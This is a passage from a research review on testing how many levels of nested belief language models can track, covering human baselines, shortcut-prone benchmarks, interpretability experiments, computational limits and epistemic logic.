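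O'Grady and colleagues found serious faults in the test. Of its 50 questions about mental states, 13 broke up into several shorter chains, and the stories did not contain the answers to seven of the questions. For their own study, they filmed four stories with up to seven levels, and 66 students chose which of two further scenes fitted each story. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, with no clear decline from level one to level seven, although they became less confident.

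With two options, 90% accuracy corresponds to knowing about 80% of the answers. But Wilson and colleagues found that shortening the chain left the answer unchanged for more than half the questions in this study and in a later one by Dunbar's group. O'Grady and colleagues had tried to prevent such shortcuts by making the two options differ in only one verb, as in "Stephen knows that Elaine knows …" and "Stephen doesn't know that Elaine knows …", but a viewer who remembers only that Stephen was well informed could still choose correctly.

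Wilson and colleagues ran a second experiment with their revised stories, which have fewer shortcuts. At level five, 30 people with no special help got 15% right, where chance was 14.3%. Another 30 got 45% right. This second group could earn a £10 bonus, was encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and worked up to the fifth-order question from simpler ones. The experiment did not test each kind of help separately, so it's unclear which mattered.

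In the group that had help, most people answered correctly at levels one and two but not at higher levels, which gives a depth of two at a threshold of 50%. If the group only has to do better than chance, it reached level four on one story and level five on the other. People's measured depth, like a model's, therefore depends on the threshold and the test conditions. *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025), a commentary on Dunbar's work, describes the evidence for his claims about high levels as weak.

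MoToMQA's adult baseline is much higher, but it is not a typical person's score. Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses, one per participant, and used the majority answer to each statement as the human answer. Each statement had about 50 responses in each version of the test. If 51 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

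GPT-4 scored 92.9% on the statements published as order six, compared with 82.1% for the human majority. The difference was not statistically significant, and You et al. count only three or four nested mental states in these statements. On the statements published as order five, people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, at 98.2% compared with 82.1%.

The 20 people in HopToM's pilot have a measured depth of one at a 50% threshold, the same as three of the four bare models. The comparison is unfair because the people could not reread the stories, while the models had the full text. The people also saw only three plots, so their score at each order depends on just three different certified questions.

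Models that think at length are better compared with the group that had help in Wilson and colleagues' study, since both could reread the story and make notes. On fifth-order questions, the people in that group scored 45%, and HopToM's four models averaged 57.9%. But the questions were different, and only the people had answer options to choose from.

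## Checking whether a high score comes from reasoning or from patterns

A model can answer a fourth-order question correctly by working out what each character believes about the next, or by relying on patterns without working through anyone's beliefs. The measured depth is the same either way. The difference matters when the puzzle changes. Models that solved the standard muddy children puzzles almost perfectly did poorly when each agent could see different foreheads. A tester can tell the two methods apart by comparing the results each would produce.

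| | If the model reasons about beliefs | If the model relies on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Success carries over to new kinds of story and question | Success carries over only where the pattern still gives the right answer |
| Errors | The model drops a layer of belief or loses a fact | The model gives the answer that the pattern gives |
| Depth curve | Accuracy stays level or falls as the order rises | Accuracy depends on how well the pattern fits each order, and may rise |
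| Internal processing | Changing the model's record of who saw what changes the answer to match | Changing a superficial cue changes the answer, even if nobody's beliefs have changed |

These predictions have exceptions. A broad enough pattern can still produce correct answers after many changes to the story, and a model that reasons well can fail a new test because the text is hard to follow.

### What small models learn from training

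If a very small model reaches a high score after brief training, the questions probably contain a pattern that is easy to learn. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions. They generated 2,000 of these with Hi-ToM's program, using only orders zero to three, and took the rest from ExploreToM. They then tested the models on 600 new fourth-order questions.

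They compared two training methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if both the answer and the format are correct. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to produce the correct answers without any reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Fourth-order accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers |
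|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

Without this training, the much larger GPT-4o scored 46.2%. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have learned to follow four layers of belief from a few thousand examples when GPT-4o could not.

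The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, it became much shorter during reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to Hi-ToM questions shrank by 88%, while its accuracy on them rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Short responses alone are weak evidence, because a model may reason without writing anything down. But fine-tuning on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so a model evidently doesn't need to learn to write out who believes what to answer these questions.

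The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing at length. Lu and colleagues gave the long-context version's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, whose fourth-order accuracy rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. When they first removed the last sentence, which often stated the answer, accuracy still reached 77.3%, so the rest of the reasoning contained useful information. That information may have been a correct account of the characters' beliefs, but a note of where the object was at the right moment would also have helped.

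Lu and colleagues print an example from Hi-ToM in which a fourth-order question takes little reasoning about beliefs to answer. The story has three chapters, and Chloe appears only in the first. When she leaves, the tangerine is in the blue pantry. Oliver, Lily and Avery come back later, and Oliver moves it to the red drawer. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The answer is the blue pantry, because the four last shared information about the tangerine before Chloe left. Only two events determine the four belief prefixes, and a model can find the answer by checking which of the named characters was the first to leave for good.

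Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, describe a similar shortcut, which is to answer with the object's location when the outermost character leaves. They report that it answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly, and 99% of those at orders three and four. Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong answer to the tangerine question. Oliver is the outermost character, and the tangerine was in the red drawer when he last left. A rule based on whichever named character left first would explain the high figures better.

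### Why a rising curve is suspicious

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, also used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. They trained separate copies on Hi-ToM questions of different orders, with 900 examples each.

| Training questions | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
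| Order 1 only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

After training on questions of orders one to three, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. A depth bound would produce the opposite pattern. In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, an agent with enough depth for a fourth-order question also has enough for a first-order one, so lack of depth cannot explain why the model missed more than a quarter of the first-order questions. The copy trained only on fourth-order questions is even harder to reconcile with depth-limited reasoning, because its first-order accuracy fell by about 31 points, and learning to follow four layers of belief should not make a model worse at following one.

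A model can score higher on higher-order questions by following a rule that ignores beliefs. Take a Hi-ToM story with one chapter and no false claims, in which five characters leave one at a time. The correct answer is the object's location when the first of the characters named in the question left. Suppose a model always gives the location when the first of all five left. The question names that character 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time at orders one to four, so the model is right at least that often. It is also right when nobody moved the object between that exit and the first exit by a named character. If each character leaves the object alone half the time, as in the tangerine story, the expected scores are about 39%, 61%, 78% and 90%.

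The copy trained only on order four scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, which is close to this estimate. It may have learned a different rule, and stories with several chapters or false claims would change the figures. But the similarity shows how longer questions can be easier for a model that is not tracking beliefs.

Accuracy can rise with the order of belief even when a model isn't using a faulty shortcut. GPT-6 Sol with HopTrace also did slightly better at order five than at order one, because a program handled the nesting.

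### How far the training transfers

In both training studies, a model trained on orders one to three, with or without factual questions, reached about 94% at order four. The researchers disagree about how well such gains generalize. Lu and colleagues say their models generalized, and part of their evidence is that the models improved on ToMi, which was not in the training data. The long-context model's accuracy on ToMi rose from 54.9% to 81.1%.

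Sarangi and Salam found no such transfer to OpenToM, a set of stories written by a language model, with questions about where objects are and how full or accessible their containers are. They trained seven copies of a model on different combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. The copies scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, while the original model scored 59.2% when asked to reason step by step.

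Training a model on FANToM's yes-or-no questions about false beliefs raised its accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%, but the improvement did not transfer to questions in a different form. When asked to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, the trained model scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% before training. A list is harder to get completely right, but a model that had become much better at tracking who knew what should still have improved.

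The two studies differ in how closely their test data resembled their training data. ToMi and Hi-ToM both use short template stories in which someone moves an object while others are away, so a rule about who has left can work for both. OpenToM has different stories and questions. Zhong and colleagues audited eight benchmarks by asking a language model to propose simple rules and checking whether any beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points. They also looked for superficial links between wording and correct answers. They found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM, but not in OpenToM. Those four include every belief benchmark that Lu and colleagues used.

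Lu and colleagues also trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM together, so their results could not show whether training on one improves accuracy on the other. Sarangi and Salam found that training on ExploreToM alone lowered Hi-ToM accuracy from 44.4% to 37.1%. Zhong and colleagues found the same with another 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 62.0% to 94.3% on ExploreToM but fell from 43.6% to 35.3% on Hi-ToM.

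Written reasoning seems to help when the training data offers no easy rule. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM and measured 83.1% accuracy after fine-tuning on answers, 78.7% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with it. The benefit of reasoning was largest on second-order questions, where accuracy was 87.7% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning and 77.3% after fine-tuning. However, an audit can find only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test. OpenToM also stops at order two, so these results don't show whether the model can track three or four levels.

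### What wrong answers reveal

A model's errors can show how many layers of belief it tracked. In the original cake story, the right answers to the first-, second- and third-order questions (Amy, Amy-Ben and Amy-Ben-Carol) are the shelf, the crate and the box. A model that answers the third-order question with "the crate" may have tracked only the first two layers.

You et al. looked for such errors in two models whose internal workings they could inspect, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Among wrong answers to certified fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter prefix. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the innermost character's own belief. Similarly, when five- and six-year-olds answered second-order questions incorrectly, their answers were mostly one order too low.

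The percentages are less informative than they seem. HopToM's multiple-choice version offers the right answer and five other places or states from the story. A fourth-order question has three shorter prefixes, so up to three of the five wrong answers can match one. A model that picked randomly from the wrong answers would appear to stop early up to 60% of the time.

In a study by You and colleagues, the researchers hid one paragraph at a time to find out which evidence the models had used. They left the text unchanged but blocked the model from drawing on that paragraph when it processed the question and answer. They then measured, in nats, how much less likely the model was to give its original answer. A drop of one nat makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

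| Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| The one that settles the full question | 16.7 nats | 12.1 nats |
| One that settles a shorter prefix | 0.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| **Wrong answers that match a shorter prefix** | | |
| The one that settles that shorter prefix | 12.6 nats | 11.2 nats |
| The one that settles the full question | 0.01 nats | 0.13 nats |

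When the models were right, they depended heavily on the event that determines the right answer. A drop of 12.1 nats makes an answer about 180,000 times less likely. When they gave a shorter prefix's answer, they depended on that prefix's event and hardly used the event that determines the right answer, so the match with the shorter prefix's answer was usually not a coincidence.

This experiment shows which event supplied the answer, but not how the model selected that event. Correct answers barely depended on the paragraphs for the intermediate layers. A model could go through Amy's beliefs, then Ben's, then Carol's and still take its final answer only from the last event, though we might expect it to use the intermediate paragraphs too. A model that applied a rule about who left first would produce the same result.

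You et al. also compared pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name, copying parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. Information about the changed character mostly went from that name to the point where the model produces its answer, without passing through the other names. The models may therefore collect the names separately instead of building one character's perspective inside another's, although You et al. caution that the experiment does not rule out intermediate nested representations.

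How a model reaches a correct answer can also depend on the question format. When questions had seven options, hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to a fifth-order question lowered the log-probability of Qwen's correct answers by only about one nat. You et al. suggest that the model often reached these answers by eliminating the other options.

### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of internal processing. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

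A language model processes text through a series of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word, and every layer can add to that list. A mechanism called attention can copy information from earlier words to later ones. Prakash and colleagues found that models answer the question using a process the researchers call a lookback. The model places two copies of a piece of information at different points in the text, and later matches them to retrieve whatever it stored beside the earlier copy. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

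1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first" of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are "second".
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the drink's own label. This information is present at layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model carries copies of their labels to the end of the prompt.
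4. It matches these copies with the labels stored at "beer" and retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" and brings that word forward as its answer. This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by running the model on two stories and copying its internal state from the second run into the first. For example, the original question might be about Carla's cup, with the answer "coffee". The second story introduces Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea. If the researchers copy the state at the end of the prompt after layer 56, the model answers "tea", because it has already retrieved the word. If they copy it between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the state contains only "first drink", and the first drink in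 the original story is beer. This answer would be hard to explain if the model had only associated Carla with coffee or tea.

A third lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model creates a label for that relation and stores one copy at that sentence and another at the question. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses the copy at the question to retrieve information that seems to identify Carla. It can then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, instead of answering "unknown". This visibility lookback is the most specific to belief, since the model could also use the first two to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?"

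The results are good evidence that a model can use a systematic procedure for first-order questions. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in two other models and in stories from Big-ToM. But their own stories had only two characters each, the questions had one layer of belief, and the experiments used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly. The prompt also stated explicitly when a character forms a belief.

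The same method could test how many levels of nested belief a model tracks. For a question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, researchers could change the model's internal record of whether Ben saw Carol watching, without changing its record of what Carol saw. If the model tracks the levels separately, only the answers that depend on Ben's view of Carol should change.

### Asking for the beliefs themselves

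Researchers who cannot inspect a model's internal workings can ask it to write down what the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a correct final answer may not be enough. Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but it also writes that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should still believe that she thinks it is in the box.

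OmniToM uses 895 short stories and tests the model in two stages. In the first, the model lists the facts of the story and every character's relevant beliefs, including beliefs about other beliefs. In the second, it receives a prepared list and gives each item seven labels, including how deeply nested it is, whether it is true and who has access to it. OmniToM scores the first stage with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the expected beliefs and adds few others.

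Across nine models, the average F1 score was about 74% for plain facts, 45% for first-order beliefs and 46% for beliefs of order two or higher. The main difficulty was therefore working out what a particular character believed from what happened. Scores did not drop further with deeper nesting, though the stories contain few deeply nested beliefs.

The models' ranking also depended on whether they were scored on their lists of beliefs or on their final answers. Gemma-3 27B, for example, came second at listing beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Conversely, Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

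In the second stage, the models labelled the order of a belief very accurately, and the best scored 97%. The best score for identifying who had access to the information was only 75%. Recognising that a sentence contains two layers of belief is evidently much easier for the models than working out who knows what.

OmniToM is better for finding particular mistakes than for measuring depth. Only 104 of its 22,343 items are third-order, and none go deeper. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, which scored only 72.9% when Bawatneh and colleagues compared them with human ones for 21 stories. Using Mistral-Large's lists as the reference instead raised scores by up to seven points and swapped the top two models. Switching to a different automatic judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points.

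A written list may also differ from what the model uses when it answers a question. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to state an if-then rule before answering, such as one linking what a barista believes is in a pitcher to what she will do with it. These models averaged 74.2% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for models trained to reason freely. But the reward depended only on the answer and the format, so a model could earn it while stating an irrelevant rule.

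Oh and colleagues then gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini. Rules from models with 3 billion parameters or more usually improved its accuracy, while rules from smaller models reduced it. Yet even the smallest models had themselves done better on Hi-ToM, ToMi and Big-ToM when trained to write rules. The benefit may have come partly from writing something short and structured, regardless of its content.

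### When is a shortcut a form of reasoning?

People use shortcuts too. In HopToM's human pilot, 20 people answered 76.7% of the second-order controls correctly but only 31.7% of the certified second-order questions. At order four, they scored 41.7% on controls and 6.7% on certified questions. Wilson and colleagues had found a similar drop when they gave people stories with fewer shortcuts. If the questions allow shortcuts, a high score is weak evidence of depth for both people and models, and it would be inconsistent to accept it as evidence in people but dismiss it as pattern matching in a model.

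A learned rule can also be a good way to reason. The rule "find the last thing they all saw together" gives the correct answer to many questions about nested belief. Someone who worked it out would have understood something about the stories, and would not need to go through every layer afterwards. Mathematicians similarly use general results without proving them again each time. On this view, Lu and colleagues' small models may have learned to reason efficiently about a narrow class of stories.

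The rule about shared events fails when one character secretly watches another, and a competent reasoner would then stop using it. Sarangi and Salam's model did not control its strategy in this way, since practice on fourth-order questions made it worse at first-order ones. A useful test of depth would check how far the rule extends and whether the model changes its approach when the rule no longer applies.

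Logic programs raise the opposite problem. HopTrace's program can answer nested questions from accurate records, and SMCDEL can solve muddy children puzzles. Both follow general rules rather than relying on a familiar story, yet few people would say that either has a theory of mind. If reasoning correctly and generally about nested belief is enough for a theory of mind, these programs have one within their domains. Otherwise, even a model that passed every check in this section might lack one.

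Researchers can make a claim about depth without entering this dispute. "This system can track three levels of belief in stories of this kind" describes an ability that a program or a person could have. The claim requires the system to handle the relations between the characters correctly, so a rule that happens to fit one generator's stories is not enough.

### Evidence that would support a claim of depth

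To claim that a model tracks three levels of belief, a tester first needs to show that it has high accuracy at orders one to three on full-order questions with as few shortcuts as possible. The tester should also score simple rules on the same questions, including rules about the first exit and the first place mentioned, and the model has to do clearly better than all of them. The model's accuracy should not rise with the order unless the tester can explain why.

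The second requirement is that the high score carries over to stories generated by someone else's program, with different plots and forms of question. The tester should keep these stories out of any training. If performance falls, the tester can ask first-order and factual questions about the new stories to check whether the model had trouble following the text.

The third check uses small edits to a story that change one relation at a time. In the original cake story, Carol leaves, and then Amy moves the cake from the box to the crate while Ben watches. The tester can instead put Carol outside the window during the move and vary who notices her.

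| What happens during the move | Where Carol thinks the cake is | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Carol is far away | box | box |
| Carol watches, and nobody notices | crate | box |
| Carol watches, and only Amy notices | crate | box |
| Carol watches, Ben notices her, and Amy sees that he does | crate | crate |

A model that reports Carol's own belief gets the second and third versions wrong. A model that answers with where the cake was when the first person left the kitchen gets the last version wrong. To get all four right, a model must track what Amy knows about what Ben knows. The tester should repeat the edits with many plots and different chains of characters, since a model could learn the pattern of a single set.

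The fourth requirement is that the model's answer agrees with the steps behind it. The tester can ask what Amy believes, what Amy thinks Ben believes, and what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol believes, each in a separate conversation so that one answer cannot help with the next. If the tester has access to the model's internal workings, they can also hide paragraphs and copy internal states from one run to another to test whether the relations in the story affect the answer as they should.

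You and colleagues come closest to this combination, with certified questions, an analysis of errors and experiments on internal processing. But the two models they could inspect mostly failed the shortcut-resistant questions without help. The researchers did not run the internal experiments on GPT-6 Sol and the other leading models, which scored higher on HopToM.

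## Where the model of a depth-bounded agent does not fit a language model

An agent in Arthaud and Rinard's logic has a depth that limits which formulas it can know, and it reasons perfectly about everything within that limit. If a language model were such an agent, a tester would only have to find its depth to predict the rest of its answers from the logic. Language models clearly depart from some of these predictions, and researchers have hardly tested others.

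### The bound moves

The logic predicts that accuracy will stay level up to a fixed bound and then drop to whatever guessing achieves. On HopToM there is no such drop, and the measured depth changes with the way the tester runs the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a clear case:

| Way of running DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Depth at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
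| Bare | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 68% | 35% | 23% | 14% | 2 |
| TimeToM | 55% | 48% | 44% | 53% | 41% | 1 |
| RecToM | 62% | 49% | 43% | 47% | 38% | 1 |
| HopTrace | 94% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 81% | 5 |

The bare model answered questions about both narratives and dialogues, while You et al. used only narratives for the other rows. This difference is far too small to explain the change from one to five.

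In the logic, following a nested announcement lowers an agent's depth, but nothing raises it, not even thinking for longer. Treating each way of running the model as a separate agent would mean that the bare model's depth no longer predicts anything about the same model with more time to think. This treatment is reasonable for HopTrace, where a program does the nesting. But Claude Opus 5.5 would also need to be two agents, since it answered 34% of HopToM's questions correctly when it wrote its own answers and 92% when it chose from seven options, even though the options add no information to the story.

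### Would a limit on computation fit better?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new word. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps, each depending on the one before, the model can carry out before it produces the next word.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems a circuit can solve without needing more layers as the input gets longer. Most complexity theorists believe this class excludes some simple tracking tasks, such as following a long series of swaps among five cups. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an idealised transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer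 can solve in polynomial time if it writes out intermediate steps and the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a related result about function composition, where each lookup uses the result of the one before, as in finding Amy's manager and then that manager's landlord. For any fixed L, a transformer with L layers can compose L functions in one pass only if it becomes much wider as the input grows. They also gave a task that written reasoning makes exponentially easier.

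A limit on dependent steps explains why thinking time and scaffolds matter so much. The limit isn't specific to beliefs, so a chain like "Portia's dog Fido's ball" should be as hard for a model as a chain of beliefs that needs the same number of lookups, and a nested question with a shortcut should be easy.

However, the theorems concern inputs of growing length, and a fifth-order question about a short story needs only a handful of lookups. The theorems therefore do not explain why leading models already miss second-order questions. One possible reason is that the models run out of layers. Prakash and colleagues found that when Llama-3-70B answered a first-order question, it retrieved the final word at around layer 56 of 80. If another level of belief required a second search after the first, too few layers might remain. This is speculation, since they did not trace nested questions, and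 the model might do both searches at once. You and colleagues also found that hiding the paragraphs for the intermediate beliefs hardly affected correct answers, so the models they examined may not search in sequence.

Models fall well short of the theoretical limit even when they reason in writing. With extended thinking, the four leading models averaged only 60.5% on HopToM's fourth-order questions. An upper limit on computation fits the evidence better than a fixed depth, but most of the errors occur well below that limit.

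### Errors below the bound

Within its depth, an agent in the logic knows every consequence of what it knows. Even an agent with depth 0 knows every tautology of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) come close to testing this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, where they asked 24 models to write, check and repair short formal proofs, mostly in propositional logic. A program checked the proofs. The problems involve no beliefs or knowledge of the world, so their modal depth is 0.

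On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini scored 6%. Newer models will do better, and writing a proof is harder than recognising that a conclusion follows. But these scores vary widely on a kind of problem where the logic predicts no errors.

Models also contradict themselves, which is a more serious difficulty for the logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a faulty step in a proof and then reject the same step when they see it on its own. For example, a model might infer "not q" from "p or q" and "p" during a proof, yet correctly answer that "not q" does not follow when asked separately. In the logic, what an agent knows in a given world does not depend on the question asked. Lowering the model's depth would not help, because the faulty step has depth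 0 in both contexts.

*KALE* (2026) describes a similar problem with facts. After ordinary fine-tuning, several open models, most of them small, gave wrong answers because they failed to recall or apply relevant knowledge they had.

The logic also has a negative introspection axiom, under which an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not, provided that its depth is at least one more than φ's. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy at filling gaps in equational proofs and found that many models were overconfident. Earlier work reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that language models can often estimate whether their answers are correct. These results suggest that models have some ability to recognize what they do not know, but much less than the axiom requires.

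In the logic, an agent without enough depth to know a statement φ also lacks the depth to know that it does not know φ. It could still know that its own depth is two and decline to answer on that basis, but a tester can't assume that such an agent would say "I don't know" at the right point.

If a model's answers are inconsistent, it may not have beliefs for the logic to describe. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that beliefs attributed to a model should meet four conditions. Roughly, they should mostly be true (accuracy), fit together (coherence), take the same form across subjects (uniformity), and guide what the model does (use). A single answer to a question about Amy and Ben does not show that the model meets any of these conditions.

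### Does "know" imply truth?

Under the truth axiom, Kₐ φ → φ, whatever an agent knows is true. Language models assert false things, so a tester cannot treat everything a model asserts as knowledge. This is easy to repair. Arthaud and Rinard note that one can adapt their logic to weaker systems by dropping axioms, and a version for belief would drop this one.

The other claim concerns how the model understands the word "know". Suppose it reads "James knows that Mary knows that p". The axioms give three conclusions:

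1. Mary knows p, because what James knows is true.
2. p is true, because what Mary knows is true.
3. James knows p. He knows a statement of depth 1, so he is also deep enough to know that whatever Mary knows is true, and he can draw the conclusion.

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) included sentences of this form in KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. They concluded that language models do not reliably understand that knowledge requires truth. The study later expanded to 24 models. James Zou, one of the study's leaders, reports in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that models designed for reasoning were still inconsistent in separating beliefs from facts.

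KaBLE's statements are about the real world, which makes it hard to test the axiom by itself. If p is true, a model may say so because it learned p in training, regardless of how it interprets "know". If p is false, then "Mary knows that p" is false too, and Suzgun and colleagues set no right answer for such cases. An invented fact would avoid both problems. A tester could ask where the cake is after a story that says "Mary knows that the cake is in the tin", which settles the answer, and after a version that replaces "knows" with "thinks", which does not.

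The results on belief are easier to interpret, and they have changed since the original study. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The prompt states the answer, which is always yes, so this must be one of the easiest first-order questions. But when X was false, the models answered correctly 48.3% of the time, averaged across prompts using "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

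The verb made a large difference. With "vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap was 28 points with "believe", while with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. The five largest models did well when the user was 0% to 80% confident, but at 100% their accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points. The logic represents belief with one operator, whose behaviour does not depend on such choices of wording.

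Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to task confusion, meaning that the models answer whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. Models were right about false statements 25.1% of the time when their written reasoning checked the facts, and 75.8% of the time when it did not. An instruction not to check the facts raised average accuracy for the four verbs from 48.3% to 80.7%, while an instruction to check them lowered it to 37.2%. The models could evidently do most of the task once it was made clear.

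The researchers did not test leading closed models, and an invented story gives a model less reason to check facts. A model could still confuse where the cake is with where Amy thinks it is. A tester can check for this by adding an instruction such as "Answer according to what Amy thinks, even if she is wrong." If first-order accuracy rises sharply, many of the original errors came from misunderstanding the question.

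### Ten marked agents and a depth of nine

Results on the muddy children puzzle conflict even more directly with the logic. In one version, all ten agents have a mark, each can see the other nine, and someone announces that at least one of them has a mark. Everyone answers "I don't know" for nine rounds, and in round ten they all know that they have a mark.

Arthaud and Rinard's lower bound on depth for k marked agents is k − 1, which is nine here. Their theorem concerns agents who speak one at a time, but the bound is the same when agents answer simultaneously. Several statements of depth 1 made together still have depth 1, so each of the nine rounds uses up one unit of depth.

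Gabay and colleagues included this puzzle in all seven of their stories, and GPT-5 answered every symmetric puzzle correctly. If GPT-5 is the kind of agent the logic describes, its depth must be at least nine.

When each agent sees a different random selection of the others, the pivotal round is always the third. By then the agents have heard two sets of answers, each of depth 1, so a depth of 2 is enough if the other agents can also follow and everyone knows this. These puzzles should have been easy for GPT-5, but it scored only 0.34 on the classic stories and 0.56 on the new ones, where 1 is perfect. If too little depth caused these failures, its depth would have to be below 2, and no single depth fits both results.

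Some of the failures may have other causes, such as the lack of a statement that all the agents know who can see whom, or mistakes in reading the grid of observations. Misreading could cause failures even in a model with enough depth, but the logic would still not describe that model accurately, because an agent in the logic never misreads anything.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to agents who learn only by eliminating worlds as they hear announcements. A language model can also use a formula learned from text, such as "If n agents have marks and everyone hears that there is at least one, the marked agents will say so in round n." The model can apply this formula to Amy, who sees nine marks. If those were the only ones, the nine marked agents would have spoken up in round nine. They did not, so she must have a mark too.

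This argument requires no nested belief, because the formula describes what people will say, which is a plain fact, even though proving the formula requires reasoning about what they know. The same solution works inside the logic. Let r be a plain fact meaning "the marked agents will say 'I know' in round nine", true in exactly the worlds with nine marks. When nobody speaks in round nine, everyone hears that r is false. This announcement has depth 0 and removes every world with nine marks, so Amy knows that she has a mark even if her depth is 0.

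Using a formula is a reasonable way to solve the puzzle, but it is not evidence that the solver could track nine layers of belief in a puzzle that has no formula, such as one where some characters see events that others miss.

We can't tell from the scores which formula GPT-5 uses, if it uses one. A cruder rule, answering "Yes" unless someone has already said "I know", would produce the same scores. The philosopher Céline Budding discusses this kind of ambiguity in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). A network that classifies cats and dogs correctly may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears just as well as one about pupil shape. An animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules. In the puzzles, questions from earlier rounds would separate the formula from the cruder rule.

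### Announcements and points of view

Three of the logic's other predictions still need a direct test. One is that an agent that starts with depth nine has no depth left after nine rounds of answers, so it can no longer know even that Ben does not know whether he has a mark. It would be surprising if a language model that had just read Ben's answer could not report this. A tester could easily check by adding a question about what Ben knows to the end of the puzzle.

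Another prediction is that taking an agent's place requires one less unit of depth than answering, as an observer, what that agent knows. Gabay and colleagues always put the language model in an agent's place. They could test the prediction by also having the model answer the same puzzles as an observer with the same information.

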